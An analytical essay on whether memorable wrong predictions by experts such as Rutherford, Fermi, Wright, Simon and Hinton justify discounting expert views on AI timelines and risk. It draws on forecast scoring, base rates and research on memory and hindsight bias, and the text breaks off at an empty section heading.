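# When memorable expert failures justify discounting expert judgment about AI

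## The argument from famous wrong experts

People who make the argument from famous wrong experts point to cases where eminent scientists called an invention impossible or very distant shortly before it arrived. They conclude that the doubts of today's eminent scientists, in this case about artificial intelligence, deserve less weight than their standing would suggest. The standard example is Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, who in 1933 dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine". By the usual account, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes such power possible, the next day.

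The philosopher Toby Ord uses the argument in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. Along with Rutherford, he cites Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and Wilbur Wright, who recalled saying in 1901 that flight was fifty years off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, had already used these cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues there that no clear signal will show that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the range of intellectual work, is coming. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the Rutherford story in 2014 to argue against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had spoken of AI timelines in centuries. The journalist Tom Chivers, writing in UnHerd in 2025, was reminded of Rutherford's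 "moonshine" by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who has called the idea of AI killing everyone "preposterously ridiculous".

Several writers who cite the same expert failures are not providing separate evidence. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a 2020 reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, the blogger MichaelA noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all draw their examples from the same four cases, and guessed that they had influenced one another.

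Some experts do doubt AI company leaders' timelines, as the argument assumes. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers considered the leaders' talk of imminent AGI to be marketing. Gizmodo described a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts who expected superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) to come much later than those leaders say.

### Three readings

People who cite Rutherford may mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another.

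The most modest version of the argument is that an expert's confident denial does not prove that a technology will never arrive. One genuine case of a mistaken denial establishes this. Ord grants that denials by eminent scientists are a reason for scepticism about a technology, and asks only that people not "bet our lives against it". His point depends mostly on the stakes. Suppose such denials turn out right nineteen times in twenty. That is reliable enough for choosing an investment, but a one-in-twenty chance that the technology arrives is still worth preparing for if its arrival could kill everyone. Chivers reasons in the same way about a newspaper reader of the early 1930s who knew that the chemist Frederick Soddy believed in atomic power and that Rutherford did not. The reader could not tell who was right and, Chivers thinks, should have been uncertain and a little scared.

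A stronger claim is that experts are often wrong when they deny that a technology is coming soon. Ord leans towards this claim when he adds that the scientists' track record isn't good enough. Yudkowsky states it outright, writing that key inventions very often seem decades away five years before they appear, even to scientists close to the work. Testing the claim requires knowing how many such predictions experts have made, including the correct ones. MichaelA objects that four cases are very few out of all the predictions ever made about technology, and that the people who found them were probably looking for failures.

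The third reading is that experts err in a known direction, saying "never" or "not for decades" too readily. If so, people could move the experts' predicted dates earlier instead of ignoring them. Showing this requires recording, for every forecast in a fair sample, whether the event came earlier or later than predicted. The evidence on AI is mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the dates that experts had given for a list of AI milestones and found six forecasts too early and six too late. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points to a case where forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier contests, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One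 did so in July 2025. That was a bad miss, but it was on one question, and superforecasters are skilled generalists rather than AI researchers.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke held that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) applies this rule to Russell, arguing that people should listen to him because he says superintelligence is possible. The reviewer admits to half-joking. To take the rule seriously, we would need a large count of both kinds of pronouncement.

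### The mirror argument

The same reasoning works against people who warn about AI or promise great things of it if the list of failures is different. AI researchers have long made premature promises. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) described a recurring cycle in which researchers overpromise, disappointment follows, and funding and careers collapse in what the field calls an AI winter. When someone posted Yudkowsky's essay to MetaFilter in October 2017, a commenter replied that AI had surely had the opposite problem, having been "ten years away" for longer than the commenter had been alive.

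Writers use failed alarms for the same purpose. M. F. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, opens with Wulfstan, Archbishop of York, who told his listeners in 1014 that the world was nearing its end. He was wrong, and readers can decide for themselves what that implies about people who now say something similar about AI.

All three readings apply here too. Wulfstan's sermon shows that a confident alarm can be false. One sermon can't settle the question of frequency, which is whether alarms are usually false, or the question of direction, which is whether AI enthusiasts reliably name dates that are too early. Anyone who demands a full count before discounting the sceptics has to demand one before discounting those who raise alarms.

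The two arguments do differ on the existence reading. The possibility that the denial is wrong is a reason to take precautions, while the possibility that the alarm is wrong is a much weaker reason to take none, at least when the precautions impose little burden and the feared loss is permanent. The difference is smaller when the precautions are burdensome, as a long halt to AI research would be.

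A reader with both lists can dismiss nearly anyone, and one response is to stop trying to decide whom to trust. *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats the split among leading scientists as a sign of an immature field and tells readers to assess the arguments for themselves. That is sound advice for those who can follow it, but most people are in the same position with AI as Chivers's newspaper reader, who turned to the experts because he could not do the physics.

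### Three kinds of claim about AI

The kind of claim the expert made also matters. Some claims are about whether AI will achieve a specific feat by a near date, such as winning the Olympiad gold medal. We soon learn whether these claims were right, and nearly everyone accepts the result.

Others give a date for human-level AI or something beyond it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects in its latest update that AI able to match the researchers at an AI company will arrive in 2027. These are also capability claims, but they take longer to check, and people can dispute whether a given system qualifies.

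Risk claims are estimates of how likely AI is to cause great harm. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

Writers on both sides mix these together. The blogger alex wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, moves within a few paragraphs from the 2027 date to the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gives perhaps 20% to misaligned AI ending normal life within a year, and then to Hubinger's figure. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. He observes that 2027, which its authors had called their single most likely year, was then about six weeks away. In the same passage he cites the odds of human extinction given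 by one of those authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, which are between one in five and one in three. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, that would count somewhat against the scenario's timing, though its authors' median dates were later than 2027. It would tell us very little about Alexander's odds, which have no date attached. Hollis Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker calling such numbers "moods with decimal points". The criticism has some force, because nobody can check a stated chance of extinction against a run of past extinctions.

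In the famous stories, Rutherford, Fermi and Wright misjudged whether or when something could be done, not how dangerous it would be. The stories are therefore directly relevant to doubts about what AI will be able to do. Russell quotes one such doubt in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, from a major report by AI researchers, that superhuman robots are probably not even possible. The stories are less relevant to LeCun, who denies the danger, so Chivers's comparison is looser than it looks. Russell's answer to "too far off to worry about" doesn't depend on any expert being mistaken. He writes that if astronomers found an asteroid due to strike in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work.

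Many AI experts take the risk seriously. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Someone who uses Rutherford to dismiss expert opinion in general can't consistently cite this survey as evidence of risk.

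### Scoring forecasts and learning from them

A single forecast stated as a probability is rarely just right or wrong. When pressed, Fermi said that by "remote possibility" he meant 10%, and events with a 10% chance do happen. Judging a forecaster therefore requires a series of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten, those they call 70% likely about seven times in ten, and so on.

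The Brier score rewards confidence as well as calibration. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The log score, in the form used here, is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.69.

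Take two imaginary forecasters and five yes-or-no questions about what AI will do by a certain date.

| Question | Did it happen? | Bold forecaster | Cautious forecaster | Bold: squared gap | Cautious: squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 60% | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Yes | 95% | 60% | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| 3 | No | 5% | 40% | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| 4 | No | 5% | 40% | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| 5 | Yes | 5% | 40% | 0.9025 | 0.36 |
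| **Brier score** | | | | **0.18** | **0.20** |
| **Log score** | | | | **0.64** | **0.59** |

Question 5 would become the anecdote, because the bold forecaster nearly ruled out something that then happened. The bold forecaster still has a slightly better Brier score, but a worse log score, because the log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily. Neither forecaster looks well calibrated. Both leaned the right way on four of the five questions, the bold one with 95% confidence and the other with 60%, though five questions are far too few to be sure. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast on the Olympiad, scored alone, gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a log score of 3.8. Both scores are very poor, but a single forecast is little evidence of how they did elsewhere.

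Scores describe the past. Using an expert's statement as evidence about the future also requires a base rate and a likelihood ratio. The base rate is how often events of the relevant kind happen. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the statement is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

Suppose that one in five proposed inventions of some kind arrives within ten years. Experts deny beforehand that the invention will arrive in 60% of the cases where it does, and in 90% of the cases where it does not. Most of the inventions that arrive then have an embarrassing expert denial on record. Yet a denial is still evidence against arrival, with a likelihood ratio of 90 to 60, or 1.5. It raises the odds against arrival from 4:1 to 6:1, so the chance of arrival falls from 20% to about 14%. The frequency reading depends on the share of denials that were wrong, which is 14% here,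 but the anecdotes are evidence only about the share of arrivals that experts denied, which is 60%.

Yudkowsky argues that not seeing how to do a thing feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two, so experts say "fifty years" about equally often in both cases. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the statement carries almost no information. He does not claim that "fifty years" means two, since people also said that flight was decades away when it was. For a denial to be evidence that an invention is coming, experts would have to be more likely to deny it when it was coming than when it was not. Philosophers call someone whose opinion points the wrong way an anti-expert, and none of the famous stories shows that Rutherford or Fermi was one.

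The famous stories of expert error are weak evidence about how often experts are wrong, because people went looking for them. *Failures in technology forecasting?* points out that finding four such blunders is almost as likely if experts are right 99% of the time as if they are right 1% of the time, since there would be plenty to find either way. Four forecasts drawn at random that all turned out wrong would be much stronger evidence. The chance of that is about 96% if experts are right 1% of the time and one in a hundred million if they are right 99% of the time.

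The base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable. Ord's class is confident denials by eminent scientists. M. F. Robbins's example belongs with prophecies of the end of the world. Williams sets out a case for scepticism that starts from the rarity of transformations on the scale now predicted for AI. Each choice largely determines the answer before anyone looks at AI itself.

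### Questions to answer before discounting an expert

1. Did the failure happen as people tell it, and was the remark a real forecast?
2. Why do people remember this failure, and how many correct forecasts have they forgotten?
3. Did the expert in the story have the relevant expertise, and was the question like the one now being asked about AI?
4. How accurate have forecasts about AI been when someone counts the successes and failures of both sceptics and enthusiasts?
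5. If the record does show errors, how much weight should the expert lose, and whose opinion should gain it?
6. Does a good or bad record on what AI can do tell us anything about the same person's judgement of how dangerous it is?

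## Checking whether the failure happened as it is told

Most people hear a story about a wrong expert after many retellings, which tend to drop caveats and shorten the time between events. Before using such a story as evidence about experts, it is worth going back to the earliest source to answer five questions.

1. What were the exact words, and who wrote them down? The expert's own publication is the best source. A reporter's summary from the same week will usually do, and a recollection from years later is weak.
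2. Was it a considered forecast, made in public? People say things in frustration or in the middle of an argument that they would never put in print.
3. Did the expert give a probability and a time limit? "Not with today's methods" and "never" are different claims.
4. Was the speaker an expert on that particular question?
5. What happened, and when? The idea for an invention, the first working example and everyday use can be decades apart.

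### Rutherford's moonshine

Rutherford spoke on 11 September 1933 at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester, where he opened a discussion on turning one element into another. Reports of what he said about power differ. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, quotes the summary in the next day's Times. In that summary, he said that a proton fired at an atom might release more energy than it carried, but "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way", and that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in the journal Nature, has "the merest moonshine". The website Today in Science History credits the best-known wording, in which the energy is "a very poor kind of thing", to The Times, but it doesn't match the text that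 Backreaction gives. The site also cites the New York Herald Tribune, which may be the real source. Within two days of the speech, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in the Otago Daily Times in Rutherford's native New Zealand, presented his opinion as a laboratory result, reporting that experiments had proved the hopes of atomic power to be moonshine.

Accounts differ on whether Rutherford limited his dismissal of atomic energy to what was possible at the time. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery of fission, quote him as ruling it out only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", a claim about 1933 that was true. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, remembered reading a flat dismissal of atomic energy on an industrial scale. In a note, his editors add a stronger remark from a 1939 biography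 of Rutherford, that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. This forecast was false, though the editors don't say when Rutherford made it.

The physics behind the remark was sound. In Rutherford's laboratory, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Badash and colleagues put the yield of each split at about 17 million electronvolts (a tiny unit of energy), but only one proton in 100 million split an atom. If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the machine used roughly six million times as much energy as it released. Backreaction therefore calls the remark perfectly reasonable in context, and Europhysics News (2011) agrees that it holds for a single reaction and fails only once there is a chain reaction. This defends what Rutherford said about protons, but The Times and Nature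 reported that he also dismissed anyone who looked to atoms for power, without limiting this to the methods of the day.

He was certainly an expert on the question, but other experts disagreed with him, and reporters found them at once. According to Badash and colleagues, an Associated Press story quoted three American scientists who accepted his view, among them the physicist Isidor Rabi. H. H. Sheldon of New York University did not believe that physicists had finished discovering new principles, and Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". Lawrence was right that atomic power was possible, but better-aimed protons turned out not to be the way to get it. Physicists as a group were divided, so the episode shows at most that one eminent physicist was too sweeping.

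The story is famous for Szilard's reply the very next day, but that detail is its weakest part. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who places the scene on the morning of 12 September. Szilard gave no date. He recalled only that he read about the speech around the time of the meeting and had the idea while crossing Southampton Row in London. According to Badash and colleagues, Szilard first went to Cambridge and proposed to Rutherford a chain of protons and alpha particles (helium nuclei), which was plainly impractical. Szilard later told a friend that Rutherford threw him out, and this may have turned his mind to neutrons. If so, he could hardly have had the neutron idea the morning after the speech. His first patent applications date from March 1934.

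Szilard's idea for a chain reaction needed an element that would release two neutrons for every one it absorbed, and he didn't know of any. He thought beryllium would work, but it didn't, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work. That same month the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that uranium struck by neutrons yields barium, the first sign of fission. Fermi's team started the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942, and a reactor first generated electricity in 1951. Rutherford was therefore proved wrong after nine years or eighteen, depending on what counts as a source of power. That is still embarrassing if his claim was "not likely ever", but much less so if it was about the means available in 1933.

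Ord notes that the forecast partly defeated itself, since it annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove it wrong. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, MichaelA (Michael Aird) argues that this makes the error less surprising, because the technology was not simply about to arrive anyway. A commenter replied that it makes the error worse, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would prompt the discovery. If expert denials regularly backfired like this, the commenter added, the greatest dangers would come from whatever experts had most firmly ruled out. Both sides probably overstate the effect of the provocation. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau described the same kind of neutron reaction in 1934, and John Dunning of Columbia University wrote in his notebook in January 1939 that he had been considering one since 1932–35. What they lacked was fission, which Hahn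 and Strassmann discovered while studying the products of uranium, not in response to Rutherford.

Rutherford also may not have meant it. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011, in a paper that Backreaction quotes, that Rutherford was following a "quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible weapon. Some of what Badash and colleagues report fits this. In 1916 Rutherford said in public that he hoped nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he suggested to Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, although Badash and colleagues can't tell whether this was more than idle talk. But in a lecture in January 1936, Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" for getting energy, if someone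 could find a way to produce them using little energy. This counts against Jenkin's argument, because Rutherford would have been unlikely to mention that route if he was trying to hide it.

If Jenkin is nonetheless right, the case is about Rutherford's candour and tells us little about his judgement. Ord thinks the lesson survives, because the public would still have been wrong to trust a leading authority's confident statement. MichaelA seems right to limit the lesson to situations where experts might have a reason to play something down, such as fear of drawing attention to a weapon.

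### Fermi's ten percent

The story of Fermi's "remote possibility" comes from Szilard, who told it on tape around 1960, some two decades after the event, and who was Fermi's opponent in the argument. Early in 1939 Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about the chance of a chain reaction in uranium, for fear of helping Germany, and he asked Rabi to tell Fermi this. Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium gave off neutrons when it split, which would make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying.

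Fermi's forecast was very different from Rutherford's. He was speaking privately, in a dispute about secrecy, and gave a number only because Rabi pressed him. He was judging whether uranium emits enough neutrons, which is a physical fact, rather than how long engineers would take. He also had not dismissed the idea. He had already raised it with colleagues in Washington, and he set up an experiment to test it. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons, and Fermi's experiment soon confirmed the result. By mid-March he was briefing the US Navy.

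If we score Fermi's ten percent as a forecast that a chain reaction was possible, it gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of 2.3, both much worse than a forecast of 50% would get. But as MichaelA points out, a single result is weak evidence about Fermi's skill.

The anecdote is more useful as evidence about how experts communicate. A commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting?* argued that, for practical purposes, a wrong forecast differs very little from a sound one that leaves listeners with the wrong impression. If experts who privately believe the chance is ten percent always call it "remote", the public can't learn from them whether a technology is near. The commenter's modern example is the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Few people would take that remark to mean a one-in-ten chance, and the commenter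 doubted that it did. MichaelA replied that listeners can ask for a number, as Rabi did. That only helps when the expert is willing to give one. Still, it is better to ask, and to give less weight to adjectives like "remote", than to discount the expert.

The commenter also argued that the exact figure is a distraction, because Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible only four years before he ran a reactor, so he must have lacked most of the information he needed. That inference is hasty. Someone who lacks information should give an uncertain answer and investigate, which is roughly what Fermi did.

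Szilard explained the quarrel by saying that both men wanted to be conservative. To Fermi that meant playing the possibility down, and to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They could have agreed on a ten percent chance and still disagreed about secrecy. The quarrel therefore illustrates Ord's modest point about stakes well, but it is a poor example of experts misjudging the odds.

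### Wright's fifty years

The only evidence that Wilbur Wright predicted a fifty-year wait is his own account. In 1908, when he was already famous, he told the Aéro-Club de France that he had said so to his brother Orville in 1901. *Failures in technology forecasting?* gives three reasons this account could be misleading. Wright may have invented the remark to make the achievement sound more remarkable, he may have come to remember a better story over seven years, or he may have said it in a moment of frustration without believing it. Even if he believed it that day, he said it once, in private, during years of work on the problem.

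A critic in the comments correctly objected that these are speculations and that there is no evidence the story is false. But the burden of proof is on the person using the anecdote, and an inventor's speech about his own triumph is weak support for a claim about how experts forecast. Wright also kept building gliders, which people don't usually do when they think success is fifty years away.

The wider claim that many eminent scientists declared flight impossible may well be true, but the list of quotations Yudkowsky linked to gave no sources. MichaelA looked up the first and last quotations. The first seemed genuine, but a search for the last turned up mostly inspirational pages, which also gave no source.

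### Harrington's reassurance

A less familiar example is directly about danger. Five years before the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, Harrington's *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen* (1940) told readers of Scientific American that physicists had investigated whether a uranium chain reaction might blow up New York and had found that it would not. The article relied on an experiment by Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, in which the reaction died out.

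The article seemed almost too good to be true, so Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, checked whether it was a modern forgery. In *Don't Worry* he confirms that it is real, and he thinks it was an honest account of what people knew, because the American bomb project was still two years away. But Harrington, who wrote it, was a staff science writer, so the article is not an expert's forecast. The French physicists had warned that their result might hold only for their set-up, a mass of uranium under water, but Harrington added that most scientists thought it very likely true in general.

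The narrow result was right, because ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction in it. Heavy water or very pure graphite absorbs far fewer, and engineers can also raise the share of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most readily. Szilard had calculated in July 1939 that uranium with graphite looked very promising, so the people closest to the work already doubted the general conclusion when the article appeared.

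Sandberg concludes from this that evidence that something fails under known conditions is generally reassuring only if nobody can change the conditions, or if the result carries over smoothly to new ones. A claim that something is impossible must also address the danger in question. He sees the same mistake in arguments that AI will stay safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself or do serious harm. The comparison identifies a gap in those arguments, but it does not show that someone will find the AI equivalent of graphite.

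Yudkowsky also supposes that in 1942, while Fermi's reactor was running in Chicago, people outside the project probably still felt that nuclear energy was fifty years away. MichaelA objected that wartime secrecy makes this a poor model for AI, and knew of no evidence about what outsiders believed. Badash and colleagues provide some evidence from 1939. Newspapers discussed uranium bombs and power plants all year, so the possibility was no secret, but most physicists expected that if anyone built a bomb, it would be the next generation. In April, Niels Bohr argued that a bomb could not be built because it would take "the entire efforts of a country". The United States later spent two billion dollars building one. This account covers only one technology, but it describes the views of a whole community, so it is better evidence than any of the famous quotations that experts expected technology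 to arrive later than it did.

### How many excuses to allow

Nearly every case now has an excuse. Rutherford may have meant only protons, Fermi may have meant ten percent, and Wright may just have been tired. One commenter thought this was the real problem. They argued that the average expert prediction of the twentieth century probably has flaws as bad as these, and that a determined defender can always find some reason why a failed prediction was not serious, which would mean that no expert has ever been wrong.

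We can meet this objection by applying the checklist as strictly to successes as to failures. Frederick Soddy, the hero of Chivers's version of the Rutherford story, correctly predicted that people would one day harness the atom. But he gave no date, and Badash and colleagues find that nobody before 1939 foresaw the splitting of heavy atoms that made it possible. If a missing deadline counts in Rutherford's favour, it must also count against Soddy. Enthusiasts had failures too. In January 1933 Karl Compton, the president of MIT, prompted the headline "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force", but the headline is not Compton's own forecast, just as a cabled summary is not Rutherford's.

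Checking strictly also turns up better examples than the famous ones. In 1924 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to travel to the moon before they could release useful atomic energy, but a reactor was generating electricity eighteen years before the first moon landing. Haldane was not a physicist, but Bohr was, and in an address to the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences in January 1936 he said of releasing atomic energy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". This was a considered public statement by a leading expert, less than three years before the discovery of fission. He gave no deadline and hedged with "seems", but he is still a better physicist to compare with today's AI sceptics than Rutherford.

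### Four stories about AI

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and the best-known early critic of AI, wrote in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, that no program could yet play even amateur chess. The story told about him is that he declared no computer would ever play decent chess, and then lost to one. He did lose to a program called Mac Hack in 1967, but his claim had described the programs of the day, and he later protested that his critics had turned it into a prophecy. He was answering a 1957 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, so Dreyfus was right about that forecast. Deep Blue's win does count, at least in chess, against his broader view that programs could not match skilled human intuition by calculation.

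In 1965, Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The forecast passes every test except that it gives no probability. Simon was one of the world's leading experts, and he published it in his own book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. He distinguished what machines would be able to do from what employers would find it worth paying for them to do. The forecast was still wrong, because by 1985 no machine came close to being able to do all the work a man can do.

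Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, is a harder case. In a November 1970 article in Life magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky later insisted that Darrach had misquoted him. People who repeat the quotation without mentioning this are doing what Dreyfus's critics did. They also don't need the quotation, because Minsky wrote in his 1967 textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. A generation is an imprecise deadline, but on any ordinary reading it had passed by the end of the century.

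Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists is on video. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He then added that it might be ten, which most retellings leave out. Hinton was an expert on neural networks but not on radiologists' work, which includes much besides reading scans. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021, and in 2025 they were still struggling to hire enough. That year Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

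This defence of Hinton is the same one Backreaction offers for Rutherford, that the expert meant something narrower and the narrow claim was reasonable. But a reader who holds Rutherford to his broad wording has to do the same with Hinton, whose advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if machines are about to take over most of the job.

As single cases, none of these supports the frequency reading, and an error counts at most as one entry towards the direction reading.

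| Case | What survives the check | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1933 | A public dismissal, too sweeping as The Times and Nature reported it; the one-day gap is doubtful and beside the point | Existence; one entry for sceptics leaning late, if he meant more than current methods |
| Bohr, 1936 | A considered public statement, without a deadline | Existence; one entry for sceptics leaning late |
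| Fermi, 1939 | A private estimate of 10%, soon overtaken by experiment | Existence, mainly as a lesson about stakes |
| Wright, 1901 | His own recollection seven years later | None reliably |
| Harrington, 1940 | A science writer's overgeneral report of what scientists thought | Existence, for a reassurance about danger |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | A fair description of the chess programs of the time | None |
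| Simon, 1965 | The whole forecast | Existence, for the mirror argument; one entry for enthusiasts naming dates too early |
| Minsky, 1970 | A disputed quotation; his 1967 forecast is sound evidence | None from 1970; the 1967 forecast supports the same readings as Simon's |
| Hinton, 2016 | The five-year date and the advice to stop training, with a hedge of ten years | Existence, for the mirror argument; one entry for enthusiasts naming dates too early |

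## Correcting for which failures are remembered

Bohr's remark of 1936 and Simon's forecast of 1965 are sound examples of expert error, but people picked them from a very large number of forecasts, and they seldom pick out a forecast because it was right. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, points out that experts can predict astronomical events and the results of chemical reactions, and that physicists predicted the existence of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. People don't retell most successes of this kind because they are routine.

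The selection factor is how many times more likely people are to remember or cite a wrong forecast than a right one. If the factor were 1, the remembered forecasts would be a fair sample. The higher it is, the more the remembered forecasts exaggerate how often experts are wrong.

### Memory for famous names

In 1973, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman measured something close to a selection factor, using names instead of forecasts. They played people a recorded list of 39 well-known men and women. In each list, 19 very famous names (such as Elizabeth Taylor) belonged to one sex and 20 less famous names (such as William Fulbright) to the other. Afterwards, 86 people wrote down an average of 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others from memory. Another 99 people judged whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the very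 famous names.

People recalled 65% of the very famous names and 42% of the others, so they were about 1.5 times as likely to recall a very famous name. Although this difference was modest, four in five people gave the wrong answer.

Outside the laboratory the distortion can be larger. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. If they had judged only by the deaths that came to mind, a given accidental death would have been about sixteen times likelier to come to mind than a given death from disease. They probably used other information too, so this only roughly indicates how large a selection factor can get.

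People don't always judge frequency by what they can recall. Tversky and Kahneman note that people who watch a long series of trials can estimate quite accurately how often each result came up. That accuracy may not extend to technology forecasts, because nobody sees how all of them turn out.

Repetition may add to the problem. Tversky and Kahneman also review experiments in which people judged an item to be more frequent when its repetitions were spread out than when they came close together. Someone who reads about Rutherford in Ord's book, then in an essay by Russell and years later in an article by Chivers may feel that experts are often wrong, even though all three describe the same expert. This extrapolates from the experiments, which tested how often people thought a single item had appeared, not how common they thought a type of event was.

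### Hindsight

Hindsight affects how bad each remembered failure looks. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the description, while each of four other groups also read that a particular outcome had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the description.

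English-speaking students who did not know how the war had ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher chance than those who had not. Reading the outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points and roughly doubled its estimated odds.

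Fischhoff acknowledges that learning an outcome can be a good reason to revise an estimate, so he ran two further experiments in which people had to set that knowledge aside. Students told to answer as if they didn't know the outcome still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who didn't know it. When students who knew the outcome guessed the answers of others who didn't, the gap was 8.7 points. The guessing task is the closest to what modern readers do when they judge Fermi, because they have to work out what someone could reasonably have believed in 1939.

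Suppose ten percent was a sensible estimate of the chance of a chain reaction at the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. If hindsight doubles those odds to 2 to 9, a modern reader will feel that the evidence supported about 18% and will wrongly think Fermi was too sceptical. The distortion could be even bigger, since Fischhoff found that reports of unlikely outcomes shifted the odds most.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect, averaging 0.6 standard deviations. One of the failed replications, from 2025, concluded that the original experiment does not replicate well. Hindsight bias is probably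 real, since psychologists have found it in many other settings, but the doubling of the odds is too uncertain to use as a standard correction.

Hindsight also obscures the sound part of the argument from famous expert errors. Fischhoff warns that people who underestimate how surprising the past was will learn too little from it. A reader who thinks Rutherford was simply foolish will blame him too much and miss Ord's point that something we now find just as implausible might happen.

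### How quickly advisers lose trust

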